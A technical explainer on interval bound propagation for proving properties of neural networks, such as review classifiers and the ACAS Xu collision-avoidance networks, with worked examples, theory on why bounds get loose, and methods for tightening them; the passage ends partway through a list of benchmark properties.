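# Interval bound propagation for verifying neural networks in language processing and control

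## How interval bounds prove something about a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can prove statements about a neural network's outputs for every input in a given set. It starts from a lower and an upper bound on each input number and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound on every neuron, ending with the outputs. If the final bounds exclude the bad outputs, no input in the set can produce one. The method became known through image classifiers, where the set holds all slightly altered versions of one picture. The same arithmetic works for other kinds of input, and researchers have since applied it to text classifiers, controllers and learned models of physical systems. IBP takes very little compute, but its bounds are often wider than the true range of the outputs, so it can fail to prove statements that are true.

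### Networks and properties

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and passes each resulting number through a function called the activation. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each number a layer produces is the value of one neuron. W and b are set during training and stay fixed during verification. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

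In 1949 Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct by showing that it agrees with the mathematical definition of the factorial. Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that most networks cannot be proved correct this way, because nobody can write down the mathematical definition of, for example, a correct translation from English to Hindi. People can write down partial requirements, which Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) express in a common form in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*: if the input x belongs to a set X, then the output f(x) belongs to a set Y. Such a statement is called a property, and a computed bound that proves it is called a certificate.

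Suppose a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "This movie is delightful" as positive. Let X contain that sentence and every version of it in which synonyms from a fixed list replace some of the words, such as "This movie is enjoyable". Each word enters the network as a vector of numbers, so X is a set of number lists. Let Y contain the outputs whose positive score is higher than the negative one. The property is then that no allowed swap changes the label. A set of altered inputs like X is called a perturbation set.

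A property of a controller can cover a whole region of inputs, with no single original input to alter. Albarghouthi describes one for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which takes the distance to an intruding aircraft, the two velocities, two angles and the previous action, and scores each possible steering action. The aircraft takes the action with the lowest score. The property requires that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own velocity is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60. One proof covers every situation that meets these conditions, while the review classifier needs a new proof for each review.

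Both examples reduce to a single inequality. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, the paper that made IBP known, work with properties of the form

a·y + d ≤ 0 for every x in X,

where y is the output, a is a list of coefficients and d is a constant. For the review, a·y + d is the negative score minus the positive score. For the aircraft it is the score for doing nothing minus 1,500. (Ties and exact equality need a strict inequality, a detail that rarely matters.) Verification then becomes a maximisation: find the largest value that the left-hand side takes anywhere in X. If even an overestimate of that maximum is below zero, the property holds.

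### Why testing cannot establish a property

People usually judge a network by its accuracy on test data not used in training. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) notes that the justification for this is statistical and assumes that each input is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Someone who rewrites a review to flip its label is not drawing from that distribution. A property also covers every input in X, however improbable.

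Checking every input is rarely possible. For one property of a digit classifier, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, took an image of an 8 with 84 nearly white pixels and let each of those pixels brighten independently, up to full white. They counted more than 10^1154 possible images with 64-bit numbers. Text is made of discrete words, but it also has too many combinations to check. A 20-word review with five synonyms for every word has 6^20 versions, about 3.7 × 10^15, and a network would need more than a century to process them all at a million per second.

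A stronger test, called an attack, searches for the worst input instead of sampling at random. A standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the network's error while keeping it inside X. Gowal and colleagues show a case where PGD was too weak and made a network seem robust when it wasn't. On an image of an eight, 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts found no perturbation that changed the classification. An exhaustive search found one, within the same size limit, that made the network classify the image as a "two".

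Attacks are still useful because a single input that violates the property disproves it. However, an attack that finds no such input proves the property only if it has tried every input in X.

### The interval rules

IBP works with a box, a set in which each coordinate ranges over its own interval, independently of the others. An interval from l to u has centre c = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. From here on, c and r stand for the lists of all centres and all radii in a layer.

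The matrix step of a layer, with its weights and biases, is an affine map. It sends the box to a new box with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The reason is short. Moving the j-th input by at most r_j away from its centre moves the i-th result by at most |W_ij| r_j, whatever the sign of the weight. In the worst case all these movements push in the same direction, so they add up. For any one neuron this bound is exact, since some corner of the input box attains it.

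For an activation function that never decreases, the output bounds are just the function's values at the two input bounds. If l ≤ z ≤ u, then ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u), so the interval [−1, 2] becomes [0, 2]. The same rule works for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, two S-shaped activations common in recurrent networks.

Some architectures also multiply two varying quantities, for example in the gates of recurrent networks and the attention layers of transformers. The product of [p, q] and [s, t] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four numbers ps, pt, qs and qt. For example, [−1, 1] times [−3, −2] is [−3, 3]. Multiplying lower bound by lower bound and upper by upper would give "[3, −2]", which is not an interval because its lower bound exceeds its upper bound.

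A method is sound if it never certifies a false property. IBP's rules make it sound, which can be shown one layer at a time. If the true values at some layer lie inside the computed box, then the true values after the next operation lie inside the next box, because the rule for that operation accounts for every point in the current one. The inputs lie in the first box by assumption, so the outputs lie in the last. Gehr and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for a general class of shapes, the simplest of which is the box. The argument assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so a strictly sound program has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

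Bounding a box with these rules takes about as much computation as two forward passes, however many inputs the box contains. Bounding the 10^1154 images of the brightened 8 therefore takes about as much as classifying two images. A forward pass, meaning one evaluation of the network on one input, multiplies each weight matrix by one vector. IBP does two multiplications, W by c and |W| by r, and the activations add little. Working with the endpoints throughout would take four, because negative weights swap the roles of l and u, so Gowal and colleagues use centres and radii for the affine maps and switch to endpoints for the activations.

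### A network with two hidden neurons

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are x1, between 0.4 and 0.6, and x2, between 0.1 and 0.3. It computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
y = h1 − h2.

The input centres are 0.5 and 0.2, and both radii are 0.1. Before the ReLU, the first neuron has centre 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives the interval [0.1, 0.5]. The second has centre 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the same radius, which gives [0, 0.4]. Neither interval contains negative numbers, so the ReLU leaves both unchanged. The output has centre 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

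| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| h2 | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] |
| y | [−0.3, 0.5] | [−0.1, 0.3] |

The true range of y is easy to find here because both ReLUs pass their input through unchanged on the whole box. So y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 0.5) = 0.5 − 2·x2. x1 cancels, and y runs from −0.1 to 0.3.

IBP therefore proves the property "y is at most 0.6", with 0.1 to spare. It does not prove the true property "y is at least −0.2", because its lower bound is −0.3. Reaching that bound would take h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0.4 at the same time. No input produces both, since the first requires x1 = 0.4 and the second requires x1 = 0.6. The box around h1 and h2 still includes this combination because it bounds each value separately.

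A method is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true property. The example shows that IBP is incomplete, and more time would not help because its calculation has already finished. Complete methods encode the network as a system of logical or integer constraints and in effect work through its cases, which can take exponential time. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large instances. Gowal and colleagues allowed an exact solver ten minutes per image when they ran it on small image classifiers.

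A proof can also fail before the first layer, when the inputs do not fill a box. Gehr and colleagues give an example with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the single output 2·x1 − x2. The output is never below −1 on these points, but the smallest box around them also contains (0, 3), where the output is −3. IBP therefore cannot prove that the output is at least −2, even though this is true for all four points. Synonyms cause the same problem, because the vectors of five synonyms are scattered points and the box around them is mostly empty.

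The slack can also matter at the last layer, where Gowal and colleagues reduce it by combining the property with the final affine map before computing the bound. Suppose the two hidden neurons above feed a classifier with scores s1 = h1 + h2 and s2 = h2. Bounding the scores separately puts s1 in [0.1, 0.9] and s2 in [0, 0.4], which doesn't rule out s2 exceeding s1. But s1 − s2 equals h1, which is at least 0.1, so bounding the difference proves that the first class wins on the entire box.

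### What a failed proof means

When IBP does not prove a property, the property may be false, or it may be true and the bound too loose. The bound alone does not show which. A counterexample would show that the property is false, because anyone can run that input through the network and see the failure. The bound y ≥ −0.3 does not provide one, and in the example none exists. Liu and colleagues let a solver return "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and they warn that a solver that overestimates the set of outputs may return "violated" when the property holds. Unless such a solver also supplies a counterexample, it is safest to treat "violated" as "unknown".

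It makes sense to run an attack alongside the bound, because the attack gives an upper limit on the network's minimum output and the bound gives a lower limit. In the example, evaluating the network at the centre of the box gives y = 0.1, so the minimum of y is at most 0.1. Trying the corner x1 = 0.4, x2 = 0.3 lowers that limit to −0.1. IBP shows that the minimum is at least −0.3. The threshold of −0.2 lies between these limits, so they don't settle whether the minimum is above it. A stronger attack would not help, because −0.1 is the true minimum. Settling the question requires a tighter bound, for instance from splitting the input box and bounding each part separately.

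The same bracket applies to a whole test set. An attack yields the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies, either as given or after an alteration the attack found. Verification yields the share that it could not prove safe, called the verified error. The true worst-case error lies between the two. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network provably gives the right answer under every allowed alteration, or one minus the verified error. It is a pessimistic figure because it counts every unproven input as an error. Gowal and colleagues, for example, counted an image as an error whenever their solvers ran out of time, so the network may be robust on some of those images.

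### Origins

The interval rules are much older than their use on neural networks. Versions of interval arithmetic may have appeared in print as early as the 1920s, but its modern development began with the American mathematician Ramon Moore. According to *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore* (Hansen, 2001), Moore conceived the idea in the spring of 1958, had a report out on a computer implementation by January 1959, and followed it with a Stanford dissertation in 1962 and the book *Interval Analysis* in 1966. Moore's purpose was to track error in numerical computation, from both machine rounding and uncertainty in the initial data.

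Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derives interval arithmetic from elementary facts about inequalities and tries it on the recurrence I_n = 1 − n·I_(n−1). The starting value is known to two decimal places, which gives the interval [0.63, 0.64]. After seven steps the interval is [−39.6, 10.8], while the correct value is about 0.112. The interval is this wide because the calculation is sensitive to its starting value. Step n multiplies any initial error by n, so seven steps multiply an error of 0.01 by 5,040. A bound is loose only to the extent that it includes values no input can produce, and this one is not loose, since each number in the final interval comes from some starting value in [0.63, 0.64].

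Moore also tells of a physicist who suspected that rounding error had spoiled some computed results. Interval arithmetic showed that rounding had changed no result by more than one unit in the sixth decimal digit. The problem turned out to be that the equations described the physical process inadequately.

Computer scientists came to intervals by a different route, through abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It is a general theory of how to analyse a program by running it on sets of values instead of single values. The sets have a simple shape, such as a box, and each operation must return a shape that contains every possible result. In 2018 Gehr and colleagues presented AI2, an analyser that applies this theory to neural networks, with boxes as one of several available shapes. In their experiments, AI2 proved substantially more properties with zonotopes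 (roughly, boxes whose sides may slant) than with boxes.

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) used such shapes during training to make the network easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues then did this with plain boxes and a different training loss. Albarghouthi dates the use of interval arithmetic in network verification to this group of papers, which is a little late, since Gowal and colleagues trace IBP to interval arithmetic in earlier exact verifiers. Their new result was how well boxes, the crudest shape, performed. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they reduced the best verified error for a single model from 19.32% to 8.05% when every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, beating methods with much tighter bounds. The paper appeared at a computer vision conference in 2019 as *Scalable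 Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*.

The 8.05% figure comes from a network that IBP helped to train, but an exact solver did the final verification. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the interval bound "can be quite weak" on networks without such training.

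## Finding out why a bound is loose

IBP can fail to prove a true property for three reasons. The input box may contain much more than the real perturbation set. The box around a layer may include combinations of neuron values that never occur together, which is called dependency loss. Looseness can also compound over layers or time steps when each step rotates or skews the set and IBP draws a new box around the result, which is called wrapping. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to find the cause before trying to fix the bound.

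### An input box that is too large

IBP's bound on an affine map is exact for each neuron, so the first layer adds no looseness of its own. If a first-layer neuron's value varies much less over the real inputs than its interval allows, the input box is too large.

A bound can be loose because the input box contains many points that are not valid inputs. This mostly affects text. *NLP Verification* (2024) notes that every point in an image's input space is a valid image, whereas the box around a few synonyms is mostly empty. Suppose a word has a single synonym, and the two word vectors differ by d_j in coordinate j. Swapping the words changes the weighted sum of a neuron with weights w_j by |Σ w_j d_j|. The box lets each coordinate vary independently, so the neuron's interval has width Σ |w_j d_j|. If the vectors have 300 coordinates and the terms w_j d_j are equal in size with random signs,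 the interval is about 22 times as wide as the average true change.

If an attack that can search the whole box finds a misclassified point, and no allowed sentence has that vector, the property is false on the box but may still be true for the sentences. A tighter bounding method can't fix this, since even a complete solver would report a violation. Verifying the property for the sentences requires a smaller input set that excludes such points.

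### Dependency loss between two layers

The simplest case of dependency loss is the expression x − x. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) evaluates it for x between 0 and 1. The true value is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1], because it treats the two copies of x as separate quantities.

A network makes such copies whenever one input feeds several neurons and a later layer combines them. Take two layers with weight matrices W1 and W2 and no activation in between. Biases shift the centre of a box and leave its radius alone, so they don't matter here. Multiplying the matrices first gives a single affine map, for which the box rule is exact. IBP applies the rule once per layer instead. For an input box with radii r, this gives

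true radius = |W2 W1| r
IBP radius = |W2| |W1| r.

The difference is in when the minus signs disappear. For output i and input j, the two formulas contain the entries

|Σ_k W2_ik W1_kj| and Σ_k |W2_ik W1_kj|.

Each k stands for a path from the input through hidden neuron k to the output. In the real network, paths with opposite signs partly or completely cancel. IBP adds up their sizes, so its radius is never smaller than the true one.

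In the two-neuron network worked through earlier, both ReLUs pass their input through unchanged on the whole box, so the formulas apply. W1 has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and W2 is (1, −1), so W2 W1 is (0, −2) and |W2| |W1| is (2, 2). With both input radii at 0.1, the true output radius is 0.2 and the IBP radius is 0.4. All the looseness comes from x1, which reaches the output along one path with weight +1 and another with weight −1. The two weights cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values. Both paths from x2 have weight −1, so IBP computes the contribution of x2 exactly.

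Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define the tightness of a bound as the true radius divided by the IBP radius, where the true radius is that of the smallest box containing all the outputs. In the example it is 0.5. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that almost all of the interval is looseness. (Some papers use the word for the width of the interval itself, which is a different thing. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the intervals wider and leaves this ratio unchanged.)

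Mao and colleagues also work out when two linear layers have a tightness of exactly 1 for every input box. All paths with nonzero weight between a given input and a given output must have the same sign. Networks without negative weights meet this condition, as do some others, but it is still very restrictive. If no weight is zero, then for any two outputs, either every input moves both in the same direction or every input moves them in opposite directions. In such a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, a designer could choose only 19 of the 100 signs in W2 W1 freely.

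In a ReLU network, a ReLU whose input stays positive on the whole box changes nothing, and one whose input stays negative outputs zero, so its neuron can be deleted. If every neuron is one of these two kinds, the network is linear on the box and the same ratio applies. It no longer applies when some neurons are unstable, meaning their input can have either sign within the box. Mao and colleagues therefore compute a local tightness, for a box so small that no neuron is unstable. They checked it against exact solutions for a small convolutional network on MNIST. The average error was at most 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05, the size used in training, and 2.2% at 0.1. So local tightness, which takes only a few matrix products to compute, is a fair guide for boxes of practical size, at least on networks like that one.

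### Width and depth

Cancellation matters more when there are more paths. With random weights, a sum of n terms of either sign grows roughly like √n, while the sum of their sizes grows like n. For two linear layers with n hidden neurons and independent, normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues derive an exact formula for the ratio of the expected radii, which for large n is close to

√(π / 2n).

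The ratio equals 1 for a single hidden neuron, because a single path has nothing to cancel with. It is 0.79 for two neurons, about 0.18 for 50, and 0.056 for 500. With ReLUs between the layers, the ratio is about √2 times as large in wide networks, because about half the neurons are off and only half the paths remain.

Depth loosens the bounds more than width does. With L layers and at least n neurons in each hidden layer, the tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2, rounded down. Six linear layers of width 500 therefore have a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, which makes the IBP radius more than 5,000 times the true one. Smaller starting weights don't help, because they shrink both radii by the same factor. In measurements on untrained convolutional networks, with and without ReLUs, tightness also declined gradually with width and exponentially with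 depth.

Bounds on trained networks can be just as loose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 for a four-layer convolutional network trained on PGD attacks against pixel changes of up to 2/255. The same architecture trained on IBP bounds reached 0.80, but its clean accuracy was considerably lower.

*NLP Verification* gives a rule of thumb that IBP cannot certify non-trivial robustness in networks of more than about ten layers. The exponential decline in tightness with depth makes this plausible for networks trained in the ordinary way. But the limit isn't fixed, because tightness depends on the weights. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on IBP bounds, tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers, then rose.

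### Wrapping

Wrapping is dependency loss that repeats. It deserves its own name because it can make bounds grow without limit around a system that is settling down. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A state h with two coordinates starts at zero and follows the rule

h_t = U h_(t−1) + b x_t, where U = 0.6 [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] and b = (0.5, 0.5).

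The input x_t is noise between −e and e. The matrix U rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.6√2, about 0.85. Each step's noise adds a vector of length at most e/√2, and all earlier contributions shrink by a factor of about 0.85. Summing this geometric series shows that the state's length never exceeds e / (√2 (1 − 0.6√2)), about 4.7e.

IBP works with |U|, whose four entries are all 0.6. If both coordinates have radius r, the next radius is 0.6r + 0.6r + 0.5e, or 1.2r + 0.5e. Starting from zero, the radius after t steps is

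2.5e (1.2^t − 1).

The factor 1.2 is the product of a shrinkage and an enlargement. The map shrinks lengths to 0.85 of their previous size, but an upright square that encloses a square turned by 45 degrees must be √2, or about 1.41, times as wide.

| Step t | IBP radius of the first coordinate | True radius of the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50e | 0.50e |
| 2 | 1.10e | 1.10e |
| 5 | 3.72e | 1.72e |
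| 10 | 13.0e | 2.51e |
| 20 | 93.3e | 2.92e |
| 50 | 22,700e | 3.03e |

Extending the two-layer formula to many steps gives the true radii. Noise that entered k steps ago contributes |U^k b| e to the true radius and |U|^k |b| e to the IBP radius. These contributions are equal if U is diagonal or has no negative entries, so boxes do not wrap in such systems, however long they run.

If a map rotates the state by an angle θ and scales it by a factor s, the box grows by a factor of s(|cos θ| + |sin θ|) per step. This factor is at most √2 s, so the box shrinks at any angle if s is less than about 0.7. With weaker contraction, a small rotation can make the box grow without limit. At s = 0.95, 4 degrees per step is enough.

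Disks bound the example more tightly than boxes because a disk stays a disk when it rotates. Xie and Alanwar show that disks keep the state within the same 4.7e. They also tried both shapes on two trained text classifiers whose internal states rotate in this way. They measured looseness as the fall in the classification margin according to the bound, divided by the fall that the network's true sensitivity would cause. On the same weights and documents, this ratio was 4.8 × 10^65 with boxes but stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 with disks. Rotation over time adds little looseness to disks, so the remaining factor of several thousand probably comes from dependency loss elsewhere in the network.

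Another option is to rotate the box. *ReachLipBnB* (2022), a method for systems with a neural network controller, uses sample trajectories only to choose the orientation of its rectangles. The sides of each rectangle still come from bounds that hold for every state, so an unlucky choice of samples makes the rectangle wider but not unsound.

Even rounding error can start the growth. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) uses interval arithmetic to enclose a trajectory of 1,000 steps, starting from very thin intervals. The proof needed 163 bits of precision, compared with 53 in ordinary double-precision numbers. Some of that growth may be real sensitivity to the starting point, as in Moore's recurrence, but the widths alone aren't enough to distinguish it from wrapping.

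Ordinary layers skew boxes too. Mao and colleagues consider a linear layer that compresses its input to k numbers along randomly chosen directions, followed by a second that expands them again. Data that lie in the k preserved directions come back unchanged, but a box around them changes because it extends in every other direction too. For k = 100 and a much larger input, the smallest box around the transformed box is about 8 times as wide as the original, and IBP's box is about 64 times as wide.

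### What interval bounds can achieve in principle

How loose an IBP bound is depends on the network's weights as well as on the function it computes. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both compute the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. On the interval [0, 2], IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first formula and [0, 1], which is exact, for the second. Baader and colleagues use this function to show that two networks can agree on every input while IBP gives exact bounds for only one of them.

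Their approximation theorem gives a positive answer, up to a small error. Let Γ be a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let f be a continuous function from Γ to the real numbers. For every δ > 0 there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in Γ,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n#(B) is the interval that IBP computes for n. One network serves all the boxes. If f is itself an accurate trained network, there is therefore another network with almost the same outputs, on which IBP does almost as well as a complete solver does on f.

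The proof cuts the range of f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps placed on a grid. Clipping keeps each slice's interval within the slice's height, and only four slices can contribute to the error. The construction is impractical because a grid with ten points per axis has 10^100 points if the network has 100 inputs. Baader and colleagues leave open how large such a network must be and whether training can find it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a wide class of other activation functions. It also shows that converting an arbitrary network into a form that suits IBP is NP-hard.

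Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove an impossibility theorem that seems to contradict this. It concerns the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, labelled −1, +1 and −1, and networks that predict a label by the sign of their output. There is no single feedforward ReLU network for which IBP proves, for all three points and every radius q less than 1 (half the distance between neighbouring points), that the output has the correct sign on the whole interval of radius q around the point.

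It is easy to find networks that are correct on all these intervals, such as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. On [−q, q], both ReLU terms range over [0, q], so IBP's lower bound is 1 − 2q. IBP therefore proves the midpoint safe only for radii below 0.5, although the output is positive for every radius below 1.

The proof of the theorem first shows that a network that passes every test equals 0 at −1 and 1, because it is continuous, negative just outside these points and positive just inside. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points on a line, IBP's output contains that value for some smaller input interval strictly between them. So there is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 for which IBP's output contains 0. For some radius q < 1, the box around the middle point contains [a, b]. Enlarging an input box never shrinks IBP's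 output interval, so the output for this box also contains 0, and IBP cannot prove the middle point safe at radius q. For 1 − |x|, [−0.5, 0.5] is such an interval.

The two theorems are compatible because one allows an error and the other doesn't. As q approaches 1, the smallest output on the interval around 0 approaches zero, so any fixed error δ eventually exceeds the margin. No single network works for every radius below 1, but for each such radius there is a network that works. For example, let step(x) be 0 up to x = 0.99, rise in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stay there. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.99)) computes step(x), and IBP is exact on it. The network 1 − 2·step(x) − 2·step(−x) then passes the IBP test at all three points for every radius up to 0.99. For a radius of 0.999, the ramps must be ten times as steep.

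Mirman and colleagues use their theorem to explain why provably robust networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. This goes further than the theorem supports, because certification normally uses one fixed radius, far smaller than half the distance between differently labelled inputs. Another of their results applies to a fixed radius. If points are placed two units apart with alternating labels, and the output at each point must equal its label, then no ReLU network with one hidden layer can be certified by IBP at radius α on 2/α + 5 or more of these points (with 2/α rounded up), which is nine points for α = 0.5. This limit on shallow networks doesn't carry over to deeper ones.

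Tighter methods have a similar limit when the goal is exact bounds. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions have at least one network that a given method bounds exactly on every box. Among piecewise linear functions of one variable, such a network exists under IBP for all those that only rise or only fall. Under linear bound propagation, which bounds neurons by linear functions of the input, one also exists for convex functions such as |x|. With two variables, no such network exists even for max(x, y) under any method that approximates each ReLU separately.

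### A diagnostic procedure

The theorems concern what some network could achieve. When the bound for a given network is inconclusive, it makes sense to start by using an attack to search for a violation, first in the real perturbation set and then in the whole box. A violation in the real set shows that the network doesn't satisfy the property. If a violation exists only in the box, the box is too large. If neither search finds one, the most likely explanation is looseness inside the network, though the attack may also have been too weak.

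The next step is to find the layer where the intervals become too wide. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, measure the "difference gain", the average interval width at one layer divided by the average width at the previous layer. A gain near 1 means the widths are stable. Under Xavier initialisation, a common way to choose starting weights, the expected gain for a layer with n inputs is √n/4, or 45.25 when n is 32,768. A single large layer can therefore account for most of the growth.

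An interval can also widen sharply because the neuron's true range does, so each interval must be compared with the values the neuron can actually take. Random samples can greatly underestimate that range. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, each with weight 1 and radius r. Its true radius is 1,000r, and IBP finds it exactly. But with inputs drawn uniformly from the box, the sum has a standard deviation of only about 18r, and the most extreme of 10,000 samples lies only about 70r from the centre. These samples would make an exact bound look more than ten times too wide. An attack that pushes the neuron's value as high and as low as possible gives a much better estimate. Computing the local tightness of the first two layers, then the first three, and so on, also shows where the bounds become loose, and needs no sampling.

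If the gap is already present at the first affine layer, it comes from the input box. A gap that opens at one later layer suggests dependency loss there, most often in a wide layer. If the gap grows by a similar factor at every layer or time step while the real values stay in the same range, the cause is wrapping. Xie and Alanwar found a clear case of looseness without wrapping in ten text classifiers whose states do not rotate. The bounds were between 508 and 178,000 times too loose, but this factor barely changed as the text before the document grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, so there was no growth over time for a better state shape to prevent.

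The last test is to shrink the input set. If halving every input radius halves the output width, the looseness comes from cancelling paths. If the width falls by much more than half, the larger box probably made many neurons unstable or caused wide intervals to be multiplied together, and smaller boxes will help a lot. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) defines the excess width as the IBP width minus the true width, and bounds it in terms of the input width. The excess can therefore become small even when the tightness ratio doesn't improve. Halving both radii in the two-neuron example leaves the tightness at 0.5, but raises the lower bound on y from −0.3 to −0.1, which proves "y is at least −0.2" on the smaller box.

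It also helps to shrink the range of one input at a time. If x1 is fixed at 0.5 and x2 is free, IBP gives [−0.1, 0.3] for y, which is exact. If x2 is fixed at 0.2 and x1 is free, IBP gives the same interval, although y is always 0.1. Splitting the range of x1 would therefore tighten the bound, but splitting only the range of x2, however finely, would leave the overall lower bound at −0.3.

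## Tightening the bounds of a trained network

When a network's weights are fixed, for example because it is already in use, a verifier can still tighten its bounds by splitting the input box into smaller ones and running IBP on each, or by storing more than a lower and upper bound for each neuron. Both methods take more computation, and the strongest verifiers combine them.

### Splitting the input box

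Splitting divides the input box into pieces and bounds the output on each piece separately. The lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound among the pieces then hold for the whole box. In the two-neuron example, x1 runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.3. IBP put y in [−0.3, 0.5], so it could not prove the true property "y is at least −0.2". Splitting the range of x1 in half is enough to prove it.

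| Piece | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0.4 to 0.5 | [0.1, 0.4] | [0, 0.3] | [−0.2, 0.4] |
| x1 from 0.5 to 0.6 | [0.2, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.4] | [−0.2, 0.4] |

The old bound combined values of h1 and h2 that occur at opposite ends of the range of x1, and those ends now lie in different pieces. With the range of x1 split into k equal pieces, the lower bound is −0.1 − 0.2/k, which approaches the true minimum of −0.1 slowly. Proving that y is at least −0.11 takes 20 pieces.

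*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) uses a classical theorem of interval analysis to show how splitting the input ranges tightens the output bounds of any ReLU network of finite depth. If every input range is cut into N slices, the computed output range is wider than the true one by at most a constant divided by N. Fine enough slices therefore make it possible to prove any property that holds with some margin.

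The difficulty is that cutting the range of each of d inputs into N slices produces N^d boxes. Halving every range produces 32 boxes for a controller with five inputs, and halving again produces 1,024. For a text classifier whose input is 30 numbers per sentence, the same two steps produce 1.07 billion boxes and then 1.15 × 10^18. At a million boxes per second, processing the boxes from the second step would take more than 36,000 years.

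The number of cases grows exponentially only with the number of inputs that need splitting, and in the example splitting x1 alone was enough. A text can also be split by word instead of by coordinate, with one case for each choice of a word. If every word has five synonyms, there are six choices per word, so splitting on three words makes 6³ = 216 cases and leaves the other words as boxes. Splitting on all 20 words of a review means checking every version individually.

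### Symbolic intervals

Symbolic intervals reduce dependency loss without splitting. Each neuron has two linear formulas in the network's inputs, one never above its value and one never below it. Later layers add and subtract these formulas, so terms with opposite signs cancel as they do in the real network.

In the example, the formulas for h1 and h2 pass through the ReLUs unchanged, and subtracting them gives y = 0.5 − 2·x2. This yields the exact range, [−0.1, 0.3], without splitting.

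Unstable neurons, whose input can have either sign, are harder because ReLU is not linear on their range. Wang and colleagues' verifier, ReluVal, sets the lower formula of an unstable neuron to 0. It replaces the upper formula with its largest value on the box, unless that formula is positive on the whole box.

Suppose x2 ranges from 0 to 0.3 instead. The input of h2 then ranges from −0.1 to 0.4, which makes h2 unstable, so ReluVal replaces it with the constant bounds 0 and 0.4. With this one unstable neuron, ReluVal loses its advantage over IBP. Both methods give bounds of [−0.3, 0.6] on y, while the true range is [−0.1, 0.5].

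The two formulas take more numbers per neuron as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs, they take 12, compared with two for a box. With 6,000 inputs, as in a review of 20 words with 300 coordinates each, they take about 12,000.

### ReluVal and the ACAS Xu networks

The collision-avoidance network described earlier belongs to ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous actions and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the action with the lowest score.

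Researchers have long used ten properties of these networks as a benchmark. Four of them apply to most or all of the networks:

- If a much slower intruder is far away, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1,500.
- In the same situation, that score is never the highest of the five.
- If an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
- The same holds if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the aircraft itself.

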